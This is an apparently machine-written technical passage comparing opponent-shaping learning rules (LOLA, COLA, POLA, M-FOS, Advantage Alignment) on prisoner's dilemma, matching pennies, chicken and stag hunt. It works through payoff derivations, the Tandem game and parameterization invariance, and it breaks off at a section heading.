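# Opponent-Shaping Algorithms Compared on Matching Pennies, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

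## The four games and how a shaper's gains are counted

Opponent shaping is a family of learning rules for agents that learn alongside other learning agents. An agent that follows such a rule (a shaper) chooses its behaviour or its learning updates based on how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Opponent shaping belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error, each to collect more reward. In the simplest approach in that field, every agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. In games that mix cooperation with conflict, this can leave all the agents with low rewards. For example, two such agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly usually learn to defect, although both would earn more by cooperating.

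This report compares five algorithms that try to do better. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, whose agent optimises the return it will get after the opponent's next learning step. LOLA has two direct successors. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) sought update rules under which two shapers predict each other correctly. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) proposed POLA, which aims to make the update depend on how agents behave rather than on how a program encodes that behaviour. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns by trial and error how to steer an opponent across many of its updates. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Advantage Alignment, which does not use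 imagined opponent updates.

All five groups ran at least one matrix game, which a table of payoffs describes completely. These are toy games, but their equilibria are known, and in the simplest versions a few lines of algebra give each player's exact expected payoff.

### Four payoff matrices

The row player's payoff comes first in each matrix below. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

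In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates (C) or defects (D).

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperation whatever the other player does (0 against −1, or −2 against −3), so joint defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. The two players' payoffs sum to −2 when both cooperate, −3 when only one does, and −4 when neither does, so two selfish players end up with the lowest total.

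Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. The row player wins if the two coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In Matching Pennies, the two players' payoffs always add up to 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 0.

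In chicken two drivers head for each other, and each swerves or goes straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and one mixed equilibrium. If the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, swerving has an expected payoff of $-q$ and going straight has an expected payoff of $1-101q$. These are equal at $q = 1/100$, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in a hundred and has an expected payoff of −0.01. The two drivers' payoffs sum to 0 in every cell except the crash, where they sum to −200.

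Stag Hunt requires only a certain ordering of the payoffs, which 4, 3 and 0 satisfy. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In Stag Hunt, joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. If the other player hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag has an expected payoff of $4q$, which equals the hare's certain 3 at $q = 3/4$. The two payoffs sum to 3 when only one player hunts stag, 6 when both hunt hare and 8 when both hunt stag. A player who is sure the other will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player.

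### Repeated play and the exact return

The equilibria above are for the one-shot game, which lasts a single round. In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, see each other's past moves, and can reward or punish them. A payoff $t$ rounds ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after each round, so $\gamma = 0.96$ corresponds to 25 expected rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$ to 10.

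When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated and players are patient enough, the folk theorem guarantees infinitely many equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In another, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Repeating matching pennies creates no comparable equilibria, because there is no joint gain for a threat or promise to protect.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing moves from what it has observed. Most of the experiments use memory-one policies, which depend only on both players' last moves. Five probabilities specify such a policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Foerster and colleagues justify the restriction to memory-one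 policies with William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 result that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect reduce the whole repeated game to a memory-one game.

The restriction also makes the expected return computable without simulating a single round. After the first round the game is always in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD. Let $p_0$ hold the probabilities of these four outcomes in the first round, and let $r^1 = (-1, -3, 0, -2)$ hold player 1's payoffs in them. If the players cooperate after state $s$ with probabilities $x_s$ and $y_s$, the chances of the next outcome are $x_s y_s$, $x_s(1-y_s)$, $(1-x_s)y_s$ and $(1-x_s)(1-y_s)$. These four numbers form row $s$ of a transition matrix $P$. Player 1's expected payoff in round $t$ is then $p_0^T P^t r^1$, and the discounted sum over all rounds has a closed form:

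$$V^1 = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p_0^T P^t r^1 = p_0^T (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r^1.$$

Multiplying $V^1$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the payoff per step on the scale of the payoff matrix, so −1 equals the payoff from constant mutual cooperation and −2 the payoff from constant mutual defection.

When tit-for-tat plays always-defect, it cooperates in the first round and earns −3 while the defector earns 0. It then copies the defection, so both players earn −2 in every later round. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the later rounds have total weight $0.96/0.04 = 24$, so they contribute −48 to each player.

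- Tit-for-tat: $-3 - 48 = -51$, and $0.04 \times -51 = -2.04$ per step.
- Always-defect: $0 - 48 = -48$, and $0.04 \times -48 = -1.92$ per step.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn −1 each per step. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns $-2\gamma$ per step, or −1.92 at $\gamma = 0.96$, while always cooperating earns −1. Always defecting is better only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2, and the same threshold applies to alternating between defection and cooperation, so tit-for-tat gives an impatient opponent no incentive to cooperate. Both discount factors in these papers, 0.96 and 0.9, are far above the threshold.

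Policies that condition on the entire history have no such closed form, so experimenters have to sample finite episodes, which shifts the scale slightly. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to about 0.87 over 50 rounds at $\gamma = 0.96$ and about 0.81 over 16 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$. Without a correction for the missing later rounds, unbroken cooperation would score −0.87 or −0.81 instead of −1.

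### The naive learner

Every comparison needs a reference agent, and in this literature it is the naive learner, which follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent as fixed. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the numbers that encode the two policies, player 1's update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. Usually $\theta$ holds log-odds, which a sigmoid function turns into probabilities.

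The effect of this rule is easiest to see in one-shot play. Let $p$ be the player's probability of choosing one of the moves and $q$ the other player's. The expected payoff and its slope in $p$ are short expressions in all four games.

| Game | $p$, $q$ = probability of | Expected payoff | Slope in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperating | $-2 - p + 2q$ | $-1$ |
| Matching pennies (matching player) | heads | $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ | $2(2q-1)$ |
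| Chicken | going straight | $p - q - 100pq$ | $1 - 100q$ |
| Stag hunt | hunting stag | $3 - 3p + 4pq$ | $4q - 3$ |

In the prisoner's dilemma the slope is −1 everywhere, so a naive learner always moves towards defection. The term $+2q$, the benefit from the other player's cooperation, doesn't enter the slope because the learner takes $q$ as given. A shaper tries to correct this omission. In matching pennies, the matching player moves towards the side the other favours, while the other moves away from the side the matching player favours, so their strategies cycle around the even mixture without settling on it. In stag hunt, a naive learner moves towards hunting stag only if its partner already does so more than three times in four.

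Suppose both drivers in Chicken start with a one-half probability of going straight. The slope is −49, and a naive learner with step size 1 (the value Lu and colleagues used) moves its log-odds by a quarter of that, to about −12. Its probability of going straight falls to about five in a million. Going straight would now give a higher payoff, because the other driver is almost certain to swerve, but the sigmoid is so flat there that the learner barely moves. Two naive learners can therefore keep swerving for a hundred updates, although joint swerving is not an equilibrium.

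The result also depends on the starting point in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues note that naive learners can find tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, but the learners never did so from policies that cooperate about half the time in every state. Experiments usually start near such random policies, and their naive learners end with payoffs near −2.

### Mutual gain and one-sided gain

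The baseline is what two naive learners earn against each other in the same game. A shaper produces a mutual gain if both agents earn more than the baseline, and a one-sided gain if the shaper earns more and the other agent less. In the hand calculation above, the baseline is −2. Two tit-for-tat players gain 1 each, which is a mutual gain. Always-defect against tit-for-tat gains 0.08 while its partner loses 0.04, which is a very small one-sided gain. Some outcomes fit neither definition, most clearly a crash in chicken, where both agents end far below the baseline.

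Both agents can gain over the baseline only if some outcome in the payoff matrix has a larger total than the baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total can rise from −4 to −2. In matching pennies it cannot rise, so whatever a shaper wins, the opponent loses. The same holds in chicken once naive learners have learned not to crash, because no outcome has a total above 0. In stag hunt, the room for mutual gain depends on the learners' history. Two naive learners stuck at hare get 2 less in total than they would at stag, while two that have found stag already get the maximum.

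A shaper that scores above −1 in the prisoner's dilemma does better than it would under mutual cooperation. The two payoffs in any cell sum to at most −2, so its opponent must earn less than −1, but the opponent may still earn more than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. In that case both players gain relative to mutual defection, though unequally. If a paper describes this result as exploitation, it is making a judgment about fairness that the mutual-defection baseline alone does not support.

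Scores come from self-play, which pairs two agents using the same learning rule, and head-to-head play, which pairs agents using different rules. If the choice of rule is treated as a move in a game, self-play fills the diagonal of the payoff table and head-to-head play fills the other cells. Self-play scores show whether a rule would be good for a population that uses it. Whether a single agent has a reason to switch to the rule, and how the switch affects an agent that has not switched, depend on head-to-head scores. A rule can do well in one kind of match and terribly in the other. In the chicken experiments of Lu and colleagues, for example, LOLA beats naive learners but crashes against copies of itself.

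Head-to-head scores also measure different things in different papers. In the LOLA and M-FOS experiments, both agents are still learning while they play each other. Foerster and colleagues report returns at the end of training, whereas the M-FOS scores appear to be averages over a run of 100 updates, so they include what the shaper earned while it was still steering the opponent's learning. Duque and colleagues freeze the trained policies and then match them against a range of others, and Zhao and colleagues do something similar with a hard-coded rule that always defects. Frozen opponents are a fair test of whether a policy can be exploited, but not of shaping, since an opponent that no longer learns cannot be shaped.

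How a paper reports its results can mislead readers about whether a gain is mutual or one-sided. Lu and colleagues print only the row player's score in each cell, so readers have to look up the mirror cell to find the other player's score. The LOLA paper reports each algorithm's average return over its opponents in a round-robin tournament, and readers cannot work out from that average alone what the opponents earned.

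### Which paper ran which game

| Algorithm | Game | Form | Discount | Policy class | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated | 0.96 | memory-one | as above |
| LOLA | Matching pennies | iterated | 0.9 | memory-one | as above |
| COLA | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated | 0.96 | memory-one | as above |
| COLA | Matching pennies | one-shot | none | one probability | as above |
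| COLA | Chicken | one-shot (inferred) | none given | one probability | as above |
| POLA | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated | not given | memory-one, as a table or a neural network | rescaled, several versions |
| POLA | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated, 50 rounds | 0.96 | full history, recurrent network | rescaled |
| M-FOS | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated | 0.96 | memory-one | as above |
| M-FOS | Matching pennies | iterated | 0.96 | memory-one | as above |
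| M-FOS | Chicken | one-shot (inferred) | none given | one probability | as above |
| Advantage Alignment | Prisoner's dilemma | iterated, 16 rounds | 0.9 | full history, recurrent network | no matrix in the main text |

Two entries are inferred, because neither Willi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues say explicitly that their chicken is one-shot. Lu and colleagues list a discount factor for the other two games and none for chicken, and Willi and colleagues draw the learning dynamics of chicken as a two-dimensional field, which suggests a single parameter per player. The COLA paper also prints (0, −3) in both mixed cells of its prisoner's dilemma. That must be a slip, since the payoffs are described as the usual ones and the printed game is not symmetric between the players.

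In POLA, Zhao and colleagues use a contribution game in which each agent receives $cf/2$, where $c$ is the number of cooperators, and loses 1 if it cooperated. The cooperation factor $f$ sets how attractive cooperation is, and the game is a social dilemma when $f$ is between 1 and 2. At $f = 4/3$, each agent gets 1/3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −1/3 and the defector 2/3. Multiplying these payoffs by 3 and subtracting 2 gives the standard prisoner's dilemma matrix without changing how policies rank, so a POLA score of $x$ per step at that setting corresponds to $3x - 2$ on the scale of the other papers. At the other values of $f$, which run from 1.1 to 1.6 in the reported policies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma of a different severity, and there is no exact conversion.

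The prisoner's dilemma is the only game on which all five algorithms were tested, and the discount factor, episode length and policy class vary between those tests. Three of the algorithms were tested on matching pennies, one of them in a one-shot version, and two were tested on chicken. None of the five papers lists stag hunt among its experiments.

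## LOLA, COLA and POLA: looking one learning step ahead

Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA learner predicts that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own, and it assumes that this step will be a naive one. Foerster and colleagues have player 1 maximise the return it would get after that step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

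Here $\eta$ is the look-ahead rate, the size of the learning step that the shaper assumes its opponent will take, which may differ from the actual step. The predicted step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$ because player 2's gradient depends on player 1's policy. Player 1 can therefore change what player 2 learns by changing that policy.

### From the look-ahead return to the update

If the predicted step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new return:

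$$V^1_{\text{new}} \approx V^1 + (\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^T\,\Delta\theta^2,$$

where $V^1$ and its gradient on the right are taken at the current parameters.

Both factors in the last product depend on $\theta^1$, so differentiating by the product rule gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\Delta\theta^2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1}_{\text{shaping term}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)\,\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{anticipation term}}.$$

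A naive learner uses only the ordinary gradient. The anticipation term corrects that gradient for the opponent's predicted next step, so a learner with only these two terms improves its reply to the predicted opponent but doesn't try to influence the prediction. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser studied such learners in 2010, and the literature calls their rule LookAhead. LOLA added the shaping term, which multiplies the effect of player 1's policy on player 2's next step by the effect of player 2's policy on player 1's return. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) calls the two added terms "anticipate" and "shape", and the labels here follow it.

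The original LOLA paper drops the anticipation term. Foerster and colleagues wanted to concentrate on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. With $\delta$ as player 1's own step size, their rule is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^T\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

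Later papers use the name LOLA for modified versions of the rule. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) put the anticipation term back, and Willi and colleagues call this three-term version "Taylor LOLA". Exact LOLA skips the expansion and differentiates $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$ directly. Hutter uses the exact version, as do Zhao and colleagues, who found it more consistent and easier to program. Despite their name, the "LOLA-Ex" agents in the original paper still differentiate the Taylor approximation, though they use exact derivatives rather than estimates from sampled games.

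All these versions require the shaper to know the opponent's payoffs and policy parameters. When the game is too large for a closed-form return, Foerster and colleagues estimate the derivatives from batches of sampled episodes. When the opponent's parameters are hidden, they fit a model of its policy to its past moves and use the model's parameters instead.

### The shaping term in a one-shot 2×2 game

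The shaping term becomes a short formula in a symmetric one-shot game with two actions. Let a player's payoff be $R$ if both choose the first action and $P$ if both choose the second. A player who chooses the first action against the second gets $S$, and the other player gets $T$. If player 1 chooses the first action with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are

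$$V^1 = Rpq + Sp(1-q) + T(1-p)q + P(1-p)(1-q),$$
$$V^2 = Rpq + Tp(1-q) + S(1-p)q + P(1-p)(1-q).$$

Take the probabilities themselves as the parameters. The shaping term needs two derivatives. The slope of player 1's payoff in $q$ is

$$A = \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial q} = (R-S)p + (T-P)(1-p).$$

The slope of player 2's payoff in $q$ is $(R-T)p + (S-P)(1-p)$, and its own slope in $p$ is

$$K = \frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial p\,\partial q} = R - S - T + P.$$

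The shaping term is therefore

$$\eta\,\big[(R-S)p + (T-P)(1-p)\big]\,(R-S-T+P) = \eta A K.$$

$A$ measures how much the opponent's action matters to the shaper. $K$ measures how much the shaper's action changes the opponent's incentive. If both are positive, the shaper benefits when the opponent chooses the first action and can encourage that by choosing it too, so the shaping term raises $p$. If $A$ and $K$ have opposite signs, the shaping term lowers $p$.

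In the prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA paper, $R=-1$, $S=-3$, $T=0$ and $P=-2$. Then $A = 2p + 2(1-p) = 2$, so a player gains 2 when the other cooperates instead of defecting. But $K = -1+3-0-2 = 0$. The advantage of defecting is the same against either move, so player 1 cannot make defection more or less attractive to player 2. The anticipation term also has $K$ as a factor, so it vanishes too. In this one-shot game, a LOLA learner therefore updates exactly as a naive learner does and learns to defect.

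The same holds for every version of the contribution game in the POLA paper, because $K = (f-1) - (f/2-1) - f/2 + 0 = 0$ for any cooperation factor $f$. It doesn't hold for every prisoner's dilemma. With the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$, $K$ is −1 and $A$ is positive, so shaping pushes the learner even harder towards defection. $K$ is −100 in chicken (with going straight as the first action) and 4 in stag hunt. Matching pennies is not symmetric, so it needs its own version of the formula.

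### Why repetition gives the shaper some influence

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma a player can respond to what the other did, and this makes the mixed derivative of $V^2$ nonzero. A simplified case shows how. Suppose player 2 cooperates with the same probability $q$ in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after player 2 has cooperated and $b$ after player 2 has defected, and with probability $a_0$ in the first round. The discounted share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates is

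$$m = (1-\gamma)a_0 + \gamma\,[qa + (1-q)b],$$

and the payoffs per step are $-2 - m + 2q$ for player 1 and $-2 - q + 2m$ for player 2.

Player 2's slope in $q$ is $-1 + 2\gamma(a-b)$. The −1 is the cost of cooperating now, and the rest is the value of the cooperation it brings in the next round. At $\gamma = 0.96$, player 2 has an incentive to cooperate once $a - b$ exceeds about 0.52. Player 1 can strengthen that incentive by raising $a$ or lowering $b$, which amounts to moving towards tit-for-tat. Player 1's own slope in $q$ is $2 - \gamma(a-b)$, which is always positive, so the shaping term is

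$$+\,2\gamma\eta\,[2-\gamma(a-b)] \ \text{ for } a, \qquad -\,2\gamma\eta\,[2-\gamma(a-b)] \ \text{ for } b.$$

If every probability starts at one half, these terms are $+3.84\eta$ for $a$ and $-3.84\eta$ for $b$, while the ordinary gradient is −0.48 for both. A naive learner lowers both and ends up defecting. A LOLA learner also lowers $b$, but it raises $a$ if the look-ahead rate $\eta$ is above 1/8. Below that rate, the ordinary gradient outweighs the shaping term, and the learner drifts towards defection.

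The threshold of 1/8 applies to returns measured as payoffs per step. With ordinary discounted returns, which are 25 times larger at $\gamma=0.96$, it would be 1/200, because the shaping term contains a product of two returns and the ordinary gradient contains only one.

The experiments encode probabilities as log-odds, which also changes the balance between the ordinary gradient and the shaping term. In the one-shot game the ordinary gradient gains a factor $p(1-p)$, and the shaping term gains $p(1-p)\,[q(1-q)]^2$. The shaping term keeps its sign, but its weight relative to the ordinary gradient falls by a factor of at least 16 and approaches zero as the opponent becomes almost certain of its move. In one-shot games, the three-term Taylor version of LOLA is exact if the parameters are the probabilities themselves, because $V^1$ is linear in $q$. With log-odds it differs from exact LOLA,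 and the gap grows with the look-ahead rate. Willi and colleagues saw the two versions learn differently in only one game, chicken.

### When both players are shapers

LOLA's prediction is wrong when two LOLA learners meet. Each expects the other to take a naive step, and neither does. Foerster and colleagues suggested going up a level, to a learner that expects its opponent to use LOLA. Willi and colleagues turn this into a sequence. Let $h_i^n$ be player $i$'s update at order $n$. Then

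$$h_1^{n+1} = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + h_2^n), \qquad h_2^{n+1} = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + h_1^n, \theta^2).$$

Order 0 is naive learning, order 1 is exact LOLA, and each later order assumes an opponent one order below. (Here $\eta$ serves as both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate.) If the sequence settles down, its limit describes two learners who predict each other correctly. Willi and colleagues call a pair of update functions $g_1, g_2$ consistent if it satisfies

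$$g_1(\theta^1,\theta^2) = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\big[V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + g_2(\theta^1,\theta^2))\big],$$
$$g_2(\theta^1,\theta^2) = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\big[V^2(\theta^1 + g_1(\theta^1,\theta^2), \theta^2)\big]$$

for all parameter values. They prove that the limit is consistent whenever the updates and their gradients converge. Getting there is expensive, since every further order requires one more derivative, and the sequence may not converge at all.

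The Tandem game, which Letcher and colleagues invented to expose a different weakness of LOLA, shows the divergence. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on the pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. The payoffs are

$$V^1 = -(x+y)^2 + 2x, \qquad V^2 = -(x+y)^2 + 2y.$$

The bicycle moves smoothly if the riders' forces cancel, but each rider prefers to pedal forwards. At a look-ahead rate of 1, Willi and colleagues show by induction that both players' order-$n$ update is $2^{n+2} - 2(1+x+y)$. The constant $2^{n+2}$ doubles with each added level of reasoning about the other player, so the updates do not converge as $n$ grows.

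At smaller learning rates, the updates can converge as the order increases. Every order's update in this game has the form $c\,(x+y) + d$, and moving to the next order replaces $c$ with $-2\eta(1+c)^2$. Repeating this replacement converges only if $\eta$ is below 3/8, which agrees with the measurements below.

COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the sequence by solving the consistency equations directly. Willi and colleagues represent $g_1$ and $g_2$ as small neural networks. They draw random pairs of policy parameters from a region of interest and train the networks to reduce the sum of the gaps between the two sides of each equation. For games whose parameters are log-odds, the region runs from −7 to 7, which covers nearly the whole range of probabilities. Once this sum stops falling, the networks supply the updates for a pair of agents. The method needs only second derivatives, but it requires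 both players' payoff functions, and the networks must be retrained for each game and each look-ahead rate.

The consistency loss is the squared gap between the two sides, so zero means that the two learners predict each other exactly. In the Tandem game Willi and colleagues report these losses, averaged over 1,000 random parameter pairs:

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Order 3 | Order 6 | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
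| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | $6\times10^{-14}$ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | $4\times10^{-14}$ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | $3\times10^{-14}$ |

At rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the loss shrinks with each higher order of LOLA. At 0.5 higher orders hardly help, and at 1.0 they make the loss explode. COLA's loss stays at the level of rounding error at every rate. The COLA paper's caption describes the figures as logarithms, but they are plain squared losses. At a rate of 1, LOLA's update is 8 away from the consistent update for each player, which gives a squared loss of $2 \times 8^2 = 128$.

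The Tandem game favors COLA because linear functions solve its equations there. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA's loss at a look-ahead rate of 1.0 is 1.06, far below fourth-order LOLA's 381 but still well above zero. At a rate of 0.03, COLA's loss is 0.16, worse than plain LOLA's 0.002, because the learned functions' approximation error is larger than the error they are meant to remove. Willi and colleagues leave open whether the equations have a solution in every game, and they show that solutions need not be unique. At a look-ahead rate of 1, the Tandem game has at least two, $-2(x+y+1)$ and $-\tfrac12(x+y-2)$. The networks still learned similar functions in repeated training runs.

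"Competitive Gradient Descent" (2019) introduced an algorithm with a closed-form update and claimed that the algorithm's series expansion reproduces higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that it instead reproduces higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping term, so the algorithm doesn't work as a shortcut either.

### Why consistent shapers still push too hard

Letcher and colleagues built the Tandem game to show that LOLA learners can leave a stable fixed point. At such a point, every player's naive gradient is zero and the second derivatives meet a condition that makes it the many-player counterpart of a local optimum. In the Tandem game both naive gradients equal $2 - 2(x+y)$, so the stable fixed points are all pairs with $x+y = 1$. At each of these points, the two payoffs sum to 0.

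The shaping term, $4\eta(x+y)$, is not zero at these points. Extra force from rider 1 makes rider 2 want to ease off, which benefits rider 1, so the term pushes rider 1 forwards. Rider 2 reasons the same way. Both push until the growing loss from the mismatch stops them, and both end up worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Setting each rule's update to zero gives its resting place. The figures below are for a look-ahead rate of 0.1.

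| Rule used by both riders | $x+y$ at rest | Average payoff per rider |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA (no anticipation term) | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| Taylor LOLA with anticipation term | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| Consistent updates (limit of higher orders) | 1.17 | −0.20 |

The −0.44 matches the average loss of 4/9 that Letcher and colleagues measured over 300 runs. All three forms of LOLA overshoot, so the anticipation term does not cause the problem.

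Willi and colleagues show that LOLA's overshoot does not come from its false assumption that the opponent is naive. Suppose a pair of nonzero linear consistent updates left two or more of the stable fixed points unchanged. The updates would then have the form $a(x+y-1)$ and $a'(x+y-1)$. Substituting these into the first consistency equation gives two conditions, $a = -2\eta(1+a')^2$ and $a = -2\eta(1+a'+a'^2)$. Both hold only if $a' = 0$, which contradicts the assumption that the updates are nonzero. At a look-ahead rate of 1, the consistent update $-2(x+y+1)$ equals −4 at every stable fixed point, so it preserves none of them.

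The table suggests why correct prediction helps only partly. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, each consistent rider correctly predicts that the other will yield by about 15% of any extra push, which makes pushing look less harmful than it is when both riders do it. Where learning settles, the total payoff is $-4\eta$, so the loss disappears only as the look-ahead rate goes to zero, which also removes the shaping.

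Consistency does improve stability. In a zero-sum game with payoffs $-xy$ and $xy$, which resembles matching pennies near its equilibrium, Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA moves away from the equilibrium for any look-ahead rate above 1. The linear consistent update approaches it at any rate, and faster at higher ones. At a rate of 1, each step cuts the squared distance from the equilibrium to 2/9 of its previous value.

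Letcher and colleagues corrected the fixed points in another way, with Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1, recalculated each step. The factor falls if the shaping term would turn the update against the LookAhead direction. It also falls towards zero as the naive gradients do, so shaping fades out near a fixed point. They prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points when it starts close enough and the learning rate is small. In the Tandem game, SOS learners reached an average loss of 0, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma they did about as well as LOLA.

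But a rule that gives way can be exploited by one that doesn't. Hutter ran LOLA against SOS in the Tandem game, with all rates at 0.1 and 100 runs per pairing. Two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but whichever rule the opponent used, a learner earned more with LOLA than with SOS. Two people choosing between these rules for their agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which choosing LOLA is defecting.

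Whenever $x+y$ is above 1, the SOS rider reduces its force, because its update always has the same sign as the LookAhead update. The LOLA rider keeps adding force until $x+y$ reaches 1.31. Between those two values, the LOLA rider's payoff therefore rises with each step at the SOS rider's expense, even though SOS has the better convergence guarantee.

### The same policy written in different numbers

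LOLA has another defect that better prediction of the opponent can't fix. Its update is a gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$, and the same policy can be parameterized in many ways. Suppose the program stores player 2's log-odds as $\theta^2 = 2\phi^2$ and takes its gradient steps in $\phi^2$. The policy is unchanged, but a naive step now moves the log-odds four times as far, which quadruples the shaper's effective look-ahead rate. That rate can determine whether a learner ends up cooperating or defecting, so the choice of parameterization can change the outcome.

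Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two neural networks that have the same architecture and encode the same memory-one policy with different weights. A single LOLA update turns them into very different policies. The problem is worse when a shaper has to infer its opponent's policy from observed moves, because LOLA's update depends on the encoding and the shaper can estimate only the behaviour.

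POLA starts from a different description of gradient ascent. A gradient step on a function is the same as maximising a straight-line approximation of it, minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. LOLA measures that distance between parameter vectors, and POLA measures it between policies. In the ideal version, player 1 chooses its new parameters as

$$\theta^{1\prime} = \arg\max_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}\; V^1\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime}(\theta^{1\prime\prime})}\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, D\big(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}\big),$$

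where the predicted opponent solves a similar problem of its own:

$$\theta^{2\prime}(\theta^{1\prime\prime}) = \arg\max_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\; V^2\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\big) - \beta_{\text{in}}\, D\big(\pi_{\theta^2} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ measures how far apart two policies are. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$. The two $\beta$ values set how strongly each problem penalises large policy changes. The problems are nested because player 2's predicted reply depends on player 1's candidate policy. Replacing $D$ with squared distance between parameters and both objectives with first-order approximations turns POLA into exact LOLA.

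By the invariance theorem, if two sets of parameters describe the same policies for both players, the POLA update leads to the same new policy from either set. This holds because every quantity in the two problems depends only on the policies. The theorem assumes that each problem has a single solution, which is not true for neural networks because many weight settings give the same policy. But Zhao and colleagues approximate the solutions with repeated gradient steps and report no trouble from this in practice.

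The ideal problems usually can't be solved exactly, so for memory-one games Zhao and colleagues use outer POLA, an approximation that takes less computation. Player 1 imagines one ordinary gradient step by player 2, as in LOLA, and then takes gradient steps on its own penalised objective until its policy stops changing. The penalty averages the divergence over all five memory-one situations with equal weight. The result doesn't depend on player 1's encoding, but it still depends on player 2's, because the imagined step is a gradient step in player 2's parameters.

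### Three encodings of a memory-one policy

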